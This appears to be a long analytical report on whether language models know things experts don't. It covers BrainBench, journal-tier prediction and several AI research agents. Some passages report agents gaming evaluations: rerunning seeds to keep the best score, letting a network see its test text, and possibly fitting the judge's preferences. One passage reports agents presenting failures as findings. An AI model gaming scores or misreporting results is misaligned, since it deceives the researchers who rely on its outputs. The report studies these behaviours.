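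Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, also gives evidence about how Claude found the pattern. In the session records, Claude read the DNA directly and remarked on the unusual repeats. The researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that Claude was simply recalling a description of the system, but it doesn't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to look closely at this family of enzymes.

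In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks the search more likely involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic has not published its exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the first author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

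Claude could also have learned about the enzymes from public sources. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the 2023 application may have been public before Claude's training ended. The application might have described the enzymes without mentioning the repeats, in which case Claude would have had a public hint about where to look but not about what it would find.

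Other biologists knew about the systems too. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes told The Irish Times that he and others had discussed them with Mestre for years. A literature search could not have found what Mestre told his colleagues. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, as Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged.

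Anthropic could check the suspicion about training by searching its training data for Mestre's drafts and the patent application. It could also rerun the DNA search, with the same prompt, using a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his results. If that model also found the repeats, his conversations with Claude could not be the explanation. That would show that a model can make this discovery from public DNA data. But if Mestre's account is right, it wouldn't be an example of a model finding something no researcher knew, because he and his colleagues already knew about the repeats.

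## Models against experts in neuroscience and management

Tests with many questions and many experts allow a clearer comparison than one disputed discovery, where it is hard to settle who knew what. Researchers have run two large tests of this kind outside machine learning. In one, neuroscientists and models predicted the results of experiments. In the other, journal editors and models judged research ideas in management. The models beat the experts in both, but only the first test was about facts of nature.

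### Real abstracts and altered ones

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote the results in 200 abstracts and left the background and methods unchanged. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases", and adjust later sentences so the abstract still made sense. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, so guessing scores 50%.

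The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model answer in words. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and equals e raised to the power of the average loss per token. For example, if a model has an average loss of 2.303 on the 300 tokens of a real abstract, its perplexity is 10.0. If the model assigns the altered version one-twentieth of the probability, the total loss rises by ln 20, or about 3, and the average by 0.01. The altered version then has a perplexity of 10.1, so the real abstract counts as the model's choice.

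Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the 171 neuroscientists' average of 63.4%. The neuroscientists averaged about ten years' experience. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each abstract raised the human score to 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues then made BrainGPT by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. This improved its score by 3%, or about six of the 200 abstracts, so most of the ability was there before the fine-tuning. The researchers' significance test compared how well the model predicted the text of the real abstracts before and after tuning, not how many it answered correctly. Any model that has adapted to neuroscience prose will predict neuroscience abstracts better, so the test doesn't rule out that the extra correct answers were luck.

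### Had the models already seen the answers?

Many neuroscientists post a paper online months before a journal publishes it, so a model could have trained on some of the results. To check for this, the researchers compared each abstract's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, with how far the compression program zlib could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern, though the Gettysburg Address did.

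This check can't tell whether a model has trained on a particular paper. For some models, the researchers knew which scientific papers had been in the training data, and those papers scored much the same on this measure as papers that hadn't been. The researchers suggest, perhaps correctly, that models absorb a paper they see once as part of a general pattern instead of storing its text.

Two other checks are more useful. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, though the early abstracts were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on papers published before 2023, which removes most of the doubt about whether those models had already seen the test abstracts.

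Awkward phrases or other traces of the rewriting can't account for most of the models' success. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results. They also did worse when the researchers replaced sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield, so they were using information about the particular study.

### What makes the task easy for a model

Wen and colleagues, who built the test with pairs of machine-learning ideas, call BrainBench easy because even a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters gets more than 80%. But model size is a poor guide to difficulty here, since untuned models of that size already did about as well as larger ones, and neuroscientists didn't find the task easy. Wen and colleagues also point out a more important difference in design, which is that their own test describes each idea without any results, while BrainBench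 shows complete abstracts.

Scientists write an abstract after they know the results, and usually write its opening to prepare the reader for them. If they open by complaining that researchers have neglected a brain region, they probably found that the region matters. A model can match the ending to that opening without having learned much about the brain. The sentence-only test doesn't rule this out, because removing the opening would lower accuracy just as much whether the model relied on such hints or reasoned from the methods.

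A stricter test would use plans that scientists registered before running their experiments. The models would get each plan and two possible results, and nothing in the plan could hint at the outcome. If the models kept most of their lead over the experts, that would be strong evidence that the models had learned how experiments turn out.

### Small models and backward text

Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, asked how much general ability the task needs. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters only on the 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience, and it scored 63%, almost exactly the same as the experts. It needed a custom tokenizer, the program that splits text into fragments, which kept more neuroscience terms whole. A version with 774 million parameters beat the experts.

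Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about thirty years to get through that much text. The small model was trained on far more neuroscience than most of the experts had read, but it only matched their scores. It is also much too small to reason as current models do. The paper concludes that statistical patterns in the literature are enough for expert-level scores. That doesn't explain why larger models score 81% rather than 63%. They might know subtler patterns, reason better, or have seen some of the results.

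In another experiment, reported in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) reversed every paper letter by letter and trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the result. The largest again beat the experts. The three models did slightly better on reversed abstracts than models trained on normal text did on normal abstracts, though the difference was well within chance.

Reversal sounds as if it should destroy the meaning, but there is a mathematical reason why it needn't matter. Call the background and methods c and the results r. The probability of the whole abstract is

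P(c, r) = P(c) × P(r given c) = P(r) × P(c given r).

A forward model works through the first product and a backward model through the second, and an ideal learner would get the same total from both. Since c is identical in the two versions of an abstract, comparing their totals also amounts to asking which result is more probable given the methods. (Perplexity averages over tokens, so this holds only approximately when the versions differ in length.)

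The paper describes language models as "general pattern learning machines" and warns against treating their success as a sign of humanlike understanding. The result shows that a model can learn the field's regularities without reading text in the order people do. It can't rule out something like understanding, because any system that had captured how methods relate to results should pass with the text in either order. For hidden knowledge, it matters more whether the patterns are about the brain or about how neuroscientists write, and the result can't distinguish these because reversing the text preserves both.

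The models and the experts seem to rely on partly different information. The difficulty of abstracts for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with their difficulty for the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Some of that gap is noise, since each abstract's human score rests on about five answers. But Luo and colleagues' *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* also reports that combining human and model judgments on BrainBench beats either alone, so the experts must have had some information that the models lacked. That study used a second set of 100 abstracts, which GPT-4 had altered and on which the models' lead was smaller.

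### What the neuroscientists could have done

Each neuroscientist judged only nine abstracts, including three from the GPT-4 set, after one practice question. Nine is far too few to identify the best expert, so the study shows that models beat the average neuroscientist but provides little evidence about how they compare with the best one.

It also scores people one at a time. If five experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. A vote of eleven would reach 82%, about the same as the average model. Real experts share many beliefs and would probably gain less from voting, as the five-person panels of machine-learning researchers did. Still, the model's advantage over a well-chosen panel could be small.

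The researchers excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up. This was necessary to test what people know from memory, and it makes the comparison fair in one sense, because the models couldn't search either. But a neuroscientist planning a real experiment would spend days reading the relevant papers, and nobody knows how well these experts would do if they had an afternoon to research each abstract.

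### Sorting ideas by journal

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested a different kind of judgment. They took 120 management papers published after June 2025, with 30 from each of four tiers of journals, which they had graded by standing beforehand. A language model turned each paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, without the results, the authors or the journal's name. The task was to identify the journal's tier from the pitch.

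Four models were fine-tuned on 4,479 earlier pitches labelled with their tiers. The expert panel had 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and a second panel had 174 junior researchers.

| Who sorted the pitches | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models without special training, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| Editors, average | 36.2% |
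| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models, worst to best | 55.0–59.2% |
| Two fine-tuned models combined | 60.8% |

The best single model, at 59.2%, was a version of Qwen3 with only four billion parameters. A combination of two other models got two more pitches right. The editors' figure covers 89 pitches because the votes leave out ties, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

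Larger panels were only slightly more accurate. About 21 junior researchers rated each pitch, compared with about three editors. When Gong and colleagues cut the junior panels to the size of the editors' panels, the accuracy of the juniors' vote fell from 40.8% to 36.1%. If that is typical, adding a few dozen people to a panel would not have brought its accuracy near that of the fine-tuned models.

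But the four-way score makes the untrained models look worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier. A judge who could rank the pitches perfectly but called them all "strong" would score 25%. In a separate test, models saw two pitches from different tiers and had to pick the better one. Without special training, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. So the leading models could already judge fairly well which ideas would do better, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of where the field divides one tier from the next.

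The editors had the same difficulty. They agreed moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about which tier a pitch belonged in. No editors took the test with pairs, which would have been a fairer comparison for them.

### Good ideas or familiar subjects

A model could also do well by recognising what each journal publishes. The *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier for management, and no journal in the lower tiers specialises in strategy. A model that learned to put pitches about corporate strategy in the top tier would often be right, whether or not the ideas were any good.

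The same researchers extended the method to seven other social sciences, and the results make this explanation look more likely. In economics, the lowest tier includes journals on agriculture, culture and the former Soviet countries, while the next tier up includes journals on health, population and economic history. When the best model assigned a pitch to one of these two tiers, it was right more than 90% of the time. It did far worse at separating the top two tiers, which cover mainstream economics. It was right on 64% of the pitches it called "exceptional" and 48% of those it called "strong".

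The highest score, 85.5%, was in psychology. Two of the four journals in the field's top tier mostly publish reviews of earlier research, so a model that recognised reviews would have a large advantage. The researchers attribute the high score to psychology's standardised way of writing papers and flag the review journals for separate checks.

The researchers argue that the models can't be relying on surface cues because models without fine-tuning score close to chance. But fine-tuning could teach a model to connect a subject with a tier, which other models have no reason to do when the prompt asks them to judge a contribution. When the researchers tried a prompt that mentioned lists of journals, several models named likely journals in their reasoning and matched the pitch to them by subject and style. The researchers treated this as leakage and kept that prompt out of the main comparison.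 The prompt didn't bring the models without fine-tuning up to the level of the fine-tuned ones, but the responses show that the pitches contain clues to where they appeared.

The obvious check is to leave all of one journal's papers out of training and see whether the model still puts them in the right tier. The researchers don't report this check, but they did test the management models on the other seven fields. GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to an average of 37.9%, and the three smaller models fell to about 33%. Two leading models with no special training averaged 31% and 34% across all eight fields. A little of what GPT-4.1 learned seems to apply to research in general, but most of it was specific to management or to those 19 journals.

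The editors may not have used such clues because their task was to rate the quality of the idea, while the answer key recorded where the paper had appeared. They spent a median of 15 minutes on about eight pitches, or less than two minutes each. As in the test with machine-learning ideas, only the models had practised on examples with answers. Editors with the same practice at guessing the journal might have done much better. In their actual work, editors also read the whole paper, including the results.

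One of the 48 editors got all eight pitches right and may have been able to match the models. If all the editors had been equally good, luck would produce a perfect score only about 1% of the time. That editor may have recognised some of the papers, or may be much better than the others. Testing the editor on another hundred pitches would settle which explanation is right.

### Predicting results and predicting acceptance

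Suppose that editors like ideas with elaborate theories, and that such ideas are true no more often than simple ones. A model trained on acceptances will learn to favour elaborate theories, and it will score well on test papers that went through the same editors. Training on experimental results would not teach it that preference. Wen and colleagues chose results as their target because reviewers' opinions about novelty or presentation often have little to do with whether a method works.

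Gong and colleagues call a journal's standing a proxy for quality and warn that their models may inherit a known bias towards incremental work. They think the models have learned the field's collective taste, which no single editor can put into words. If subject matter doesn't explain the scores, the models would have learned something that individuals don't know about what management journals accept. That would help an author decide where to send a paper, but it would be much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the paper is right.

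Taste also changes. The researchers trained a second copy of one model on papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the same 2025 pitches. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the copy trained on recent papers, and rated far too many pitches "exceptional". The researchers think the leading journals have become harder to get into. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the drop.

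BrainBench is closer to a test of knowledge about the world, but editors' choices can affect its scores too. All 200 results come from papers that a journal accepted. If journals prefer clear effects to null results, a model can score higher by predicting a clear effect, even where most laboratories that tried the experiment found nothing.

Replication studies could distinguish between the two. Large teams have repeated many published psychology experiments and failed to reproduce a good number of the results. Researchers could give the fine-tuned psychology model pitches for those experiments and check whether the ones it ranks highly replicated more often. They could do the same with a model that predicts results, and with a panel of psychologists who have time to read the original papers.

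## Models trained to carry out research

A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments on a computer and uses each result to choose the next experiment. An agent that tries 500 settings and keeps the best may find a result that no researcher had, but so might a simple program that tries 500 settings at random. To support the claim in this report, the agent would have to learn something from its training data that people hadn't, beyond what it finds out by running experiments.

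Two comparisons would help to separate these sources. One would test how good the agent's ideas are before it gets any feedback from experiments. The other would keep the number of experiments the same but take the ideas from elsewhere, such as random changes or a model trained on less machine-learning data. No study of research agents described here makes both comparisons in full, but several make parts of them.

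### A small model in charge of a large one

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that Inherent Laboratories trained to repeat published experiments. It started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. In each task, Faraday gets a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour on a seventh of a graphics card to reproduce the figure. The original experiment is often too big for that, so Faraday has to decide how to shrink it while preserving what it was meant to show.

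Faraday can delegate programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the final tests, Codex ran on GPT-5.5, which by an outside estimate has five trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as Faraday.

The 242 training tasks came from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. Since no formula can tell whether a scaled-down replication is any good, the reward came from other models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a marking scheme for each task without seeing the missing figure. A separate copy of Codex then inspected the finished work, compared it with the original figure and gave a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

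- resemblance to the original figure
- support for the paper's claim
- faithfulness to the method
- use of the computing budget
- scientific integrity

The reward was the average of the five. Faraday made eight attempts at each task, and training made the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

The test used 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, none of which were in the training set. On average, Faraday scored 8% higher than Codex working alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. It beat both on 60% of the tasks. The paper also reports 73% for machine-learning tasks, but Faraday trained on those. Before this training, the same Qwen model with the same access to Codex did worse than any other agent, so the gain came from the training, not from having one model direct another. Automatically rewriting Codex's instructions over 24 rounds barely improved its performance.

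These are the developer's own figures, and they depend on the judge. Unlike its rivals, Faraday had trained for hundreds of steps on this judge's assessments, so it may have learned what the judge rewards as well as how to replicate a paper. In a blind comparison, experts ranked Faraday's attempt above both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But the researchers had picked only cases in which the judge put Faraday far ahead, and they say the result doesn't show whether people prefer Faraday on average. An independent team could find out by having experts rank attempts at randomly chosen tasks.

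Faraday seems to have learned good research habits more than facts about machine learning. In one task, a network wouldn't train, and Codex tried to construct the right network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. The facts probably came from the pretraining of Qwen and GPT-5.5. All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models' pretraining data contains less about those papers, although newer experiments also tend to need more computing power.

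So I think Faraday's gain over Codex comes mostly from practice on its own attempts, and little from pooled research results. To check, one could train a second copy on replication tasks from an unrelated subject, with the same judge and number of attempts. If that copy did as well on the test, the gain would not depend on anything specific to the machine-learning papers.

Repeating a known result doesn't show that a model can find new ones, so Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variations on published figures. The judge preferred Faraday's work to Codex's on 19 of them. Half of the variations kept the experiment but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. In one, the claim is that Adam, a common optimizer, works just as well without a correction step that the original paper found to matter. The judge gives credit for supporting the claim, so an agent could score well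 by producing evidence for something false. The researchers warn that they never checked the judge's preferences against people's on these tasks.

### Hundreds of ideas and one class of students

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems whose answers a computer can score. A model proposes an idea in words, a model turns it into code, and a cluster of graphics cards runs the code and returns a score.

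The first problem was to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for teaching a small language model to solve mathematics problems. This kind of training is called post-training because it comes after pretraining. The second problem was to pretrain a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In each round of the search, some new ideas combined earlier successes and the rest tried something different. Ten rounds produced 500 ideas per model on the first problem and 800 on the second.

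The table shows results for the model that did best on each problem. The averages combine the paper's separate figures for changes to settings and changes to the algorithm.

| | Post-training: accuracy (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Pretraining: loss (Claude Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 48.0% | 3.255 |
| Average idea during the search | about 46% | about 3.41 |
| Best of 50 ideas proposed without feedback | 60.4% | 3.237 |
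| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 3.141 |

The models' average idea performed worse than the unchanged code, so they couldn't reliably tell beforehand which ideas would work. They drew plausible changes from their training data, and experiments showed which ones were good.

The third row gives a rough upper limit on how much the corpus contributed without feedback. The best of the first 50 ideas achieved 12.4 of the 21.4 points that the search eventually gained on post-training, but only about a sixth of the improvement on pretraining. Identifying the best idea in each case still took 50 experiments. The rest of the improvement came from trying more ideas and learning from earlier results. In a test with GPT-5 on the pretraining problem, ideas informed by earlier results clearly beat an equal number generated without them.

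The paper compares the 69.4% with 68.8% for the "best human expert", who was the top student on the leaderboard of a Stanford graduate course that set the same problem as an assignment. The margin is only 0.6 percentage points. Even on a test of 5,000 problems, chance would move each score by about 0.65 points, and picking the highest of 500 scores favours lucky ones.

The winning idea was also simple. Sonnet removed two refinements from GRPO, which left an older, simpler method, and then tuned the settings. An ordinary tuning program such as Google's Vizier could try the same settings, with the older method as one of the options. If it also reached 69% in 500 runs, Sonnet would have contributed little beyond suggesting the older method.

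The ideas themselves give a better hint of pooled knowledge. Si and colleagues noticed that several closely resembled papers from the previous three months, including one by Allen-Zhu on a new component for transformers. If the models' training data ended before any version of those papers was public, the models arrived at those ideas independently. But the three models proposed 3,900 ideas in total, and with so many recent papers to compare them with, some would match by luck. The researchers did not try to assess how new the ideas were.

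### The two-minute record

On the pretraining problem, the search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human result, 2.1 minutes, came from a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. Anyone can submit a faster version of the code, and the next person starts from that version. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.43. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

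The 2.1-minute result came from the combined work of many people over 19 months, and it beat the model's by a factor of nine. The contest wasn't quite fair to the models, which had ten rounds and were searching for the lowest loss after 25 minutes instead of the shortest time to a given loss. The researchers also restricted how the models could change the evaluation, after early attempts let the trained network see the text it was supposed to predict.

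But the models had an advantage too, because they didn't need to invent most of what was missing. The first 20 records were public by January 2025, and most applied or adapted existing techniques. By one classification of all 77 records, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, while the search made it 1.8 times faster. The models had probably trained on many of those papers, and perhaps on some of the contest's code, yet they didn't combine the techniques in 800 attempts.

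Agents do much better when they can read the community's latest work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps; the human record was 2,990. Its winning code combined several methods people had recently submitted.

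The company also required every idea in one run to pass a novelty check, and the agents didn't improve on the baseline. This is the closest any of these projects comes to separating the two sources of knowledge, and it suggests that the search worked mainly because the agents had other people's ideas to work on.

The test is imperfect, though. According to Prime Intellect, the agents sometimes abandoned a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, so they may have discarded good ideas of their own. Staff also intervened about 100 times during the project. And the agents read many of the borrowed ideas while they worked, so the result is weak evidence of what was already in their weights. A better test would hide all submissions made after the model's training data ended and count how many of those later improvements the model could find by itself.

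AI systems have since improved the main record as well. Wang (2026) reports that in June a system from the company Recursive cut it by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. People had already cut the record time by a factor of more than 30.

### Ten thousand outcomes and two safe ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to put the results of experiments into a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, using each idea's score as the reward. On the post-training problem, they tested 256 ideas in each of 40 rounds, or about 10,000 experiments. The average score rose from 25% to 34%, but the best score in each round didn't improve. Both averages are below the original code's 48% because an idea that failed to run counted as zero.

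On the pretraining problem, the model learned to repeat two simple changes, swapping one standard layer for another and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. Versions of these made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The model also wrote less and less reasoning before each idea, because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and failed to run more often.

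We would expect this from training on the average score. Suppose an ambitious idea runs only half the time but reaches 65% accuracy when it does. Its average reward is 32.5%. A trivial change that always runs and leaves accuracy at 48% gets a higher average reward, so training favours it, although a researcher would much rather have the ambitious idea.

The model saw no new papers during this training, so the higher average came from the experiments. But it mostly learned which ideas run reliably in this system. The same 10,000 outcomes might be more useful for training a model to rank ideas before a search runs them, since a ranking model would not be penalized for ranking an ambitious idea first if that idea is likely to turn out best. Ranking already helped the agent that Foster and colleagues tested, but it is still unknown whether training on these outcomes would make a model better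 at ranking ideas.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's automated researchers beat people by a much larger margin. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker model that makes mistakes. (Jiaxin Wen, the first author, also led the study of paired research ideas.) The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

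score = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% on a test, and the strong model would get 80% if it had trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. In the example, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

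The gap is too large to dismiss, but the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones. The agents could send answers to the scoring service as often as they liked, so their best score partly reflects choices fitted to that particular test. The researchers caught them exploiting this, for example by rerunning a method with different random seeds and keeping the run that scored best.

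The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems after the researchers adjusted some of its settings. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

The search seems to have contributed more to the result than the corpus did, though the corpus supplied many of the parts. One method that scored 0.93 combines a known technique for finding a "truth" direction in a model's internal state with evolution strategies, a long-established way of improving a system through random changes. The researchers also contributed more than the headline suggests, by giving each of the nine agents a different research direction to start from. In a second trial without assigned directions, the agents soon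 converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, and ended with a lower score. The corpus was the same in both trials, so it can't explain the difference. Without assigned directions, the agents apparently fell back on whatever their training made most likely, as a model does at low temperature.

Some methods succeeded in directions that the authors had expected to fail. The agents then knew something the authors hadn't, but they may have learned it only by running the experiment. Researchers could check this with little extra work if several of them and the agent each wrote down the score they expected before each run. If the agent's early predictions were better than the best researcher's, it knew something beforehand. Otherwise, it succeeded because it could try more methods.

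The same knowledge can lead to very different results from one attempt to the next. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five recent papers, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that were left. The agent made three attempts at each problem. Only one of the 15 attempts succeeded, and it also beat the removed method. The other two attempts at that problem used the same weights and failed, so training on the right corpus wasn't enough. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

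### Two questions without a score

All of these searches had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and time on graphics cards. One question was how to control the personas a language model adopts, and the other was how a model for data tables could detect that new data no longer resembles the old. Each agent had to write a paper, and researchers who had written the original submissions graded it.

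The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the authors, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

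The graders may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred answers. The sample is also very small. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

In this case the agents learned fairly well from the corpus. Both graders were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. That puts the agents about level with specialists at the start of a project, but not ahead of them. One paper also found that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, a small result that interested the paper's grader.

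The models failed at the search. An agent that has a score to follow can make a hundred guesses, most of them bad, and keep the one that works. Without a score, it has to decide whether a disappointing first experiment means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small. Aschenbrenner argues that training on millions of outcomes would give a model superhuman intuition for this kind of decision. The models that failed were general-purpose, so their failure doesn't test whether such training would work.

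To find out what the agents lacked, one could copy a run when the agent abandons its first idea. One copy would continue alone, and the other would get one sentence from the original authors saying which idea to keep working on. If only the second copy produced a good paper, the agent could already do the research but lacked the judgment to choose the right idea.

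## What research records leave out

Researchers learn when to drop an idea and when to persist partly from failed experiments, few of which appear in papers. A model can learn only from what somebody recorded, so it can be trained on every paper in the field and still lack that experience. Papers also often compare a new method with a badly tuned old one, their findings go out of date, and they omit much of what researchers know because it is hard to put into words. Run logs fill some of these gaps, and the private records of large laboratories may fill more.

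### A hundred attempts and six papers

Suppose 100 teams try a method that does nothing. Five of them see a gain by chance, and four of those five publish. Of the 95 teams that see no gain, two publish. Four of the six published papers, or 67%, therefore report a gain, although only 5% of the teams saw one.

More data of the same kind doesn't correct the error. If 10,000 teams had tried the method, 400 of the 600 resulting papers would report success, which is still 67%. The standard error would fall from 19 percentage points to 2, so a model would only become more confident in the wrong answer, as it does when experts share a misconception.

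Published research can heavily favor positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several figures from earlier research. In one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. In psychology, 96% of a sample of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before anyone has the results. Some of that difference may be because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas.

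Lee cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions of how reactions turn out. It is less clear how much leaving failures out harms a model. Lee proposes testing whether models overestimate the success of clinical trials, but hasn't run the test. Missing failures could explain why the 12 models were too optimistic about research proposals, but so could other factors, such as training that rewards pleasing the user.

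Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated research would worsen the bias toward positive findings, because a system that searches the literature, summarises it and judges the result can favour them at each step. He estimates that the three steps multiply the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, or about 2.2 in total. These are rough estimates based on studies of other systems, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

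A model can correct a bias if it knows how strong the bias is. In the example, teams that see a gain publish 38 times as often as teams that don't (4 in 5 compared with 2 in 95). The odds of success in the literature are therefore 38 times too high:

true odds = (4/2) / 38 ≈ 0.053,

which is the correct 5 successes to 95 failures. But the model can learn the factor of 38 only from a set of experiments that includes every result, published or not. The factor also varies. If the method were famous, its failure would be news, and perhaps one in ten of the unsuccessful teams would publish. Dividing by 38 would then give a success rate of about 1%, which is too low.

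Run logs help because software records bad runs as readily as good ones. People still decide which logs to keep, as Zhang and colleagues did when they filtered out unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues note that failures are among the outcomes people write up least often. When they tested whether methods could spot 100 failing runs in advance, the best general method caught 41% of them and raised false alarms on one in five healthy runs.

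### The old method rarely gets the same care

Even a published comparison can mislead if its authors tuned only their own method. Lee cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, a competing method that was poorly chosen or poorly set up.

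The best-documented case in language-model training concerns optimizers. Many papers claim that a newer optimizer reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, checked these claims as part of the Marin project. (The first author is Kaiyue Wen, who also worked on the predictor trained on Marin's logs. Jiaxin Wen led the study of paired research ideas.)

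Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. When the Marin researchers changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. An optimizer that was twice as fast as the old recipe might therefore have had no advantage over AdamW with a better learning rate.

The researchers then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in the same way. For each one, they tried different values of a single setting while holding the rest fixed, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and moved on to the next setting until no change helped. They measured the result as

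speed-up = tokens that AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens that the other optimizer needs.

The highest speed-up was about 1.4 times. The most accurate of the earlier claims was for an optimizer called SOAP, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately for their comparison.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, explain why a little tuning matters so much. If the loss L falls with computing power C as C^(−α), then for small changes

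percentage change in C ≈ (1/α) × percentage reduction in L.

Estimates of α go as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% lower loss is equivalent to 40% more computing power. In one of the Marin study's examples, tuning lowered AdamW's loss by about 1%, from 3.298 to 3.263, which is equivalent to roughly 20% more computing power at the same α.

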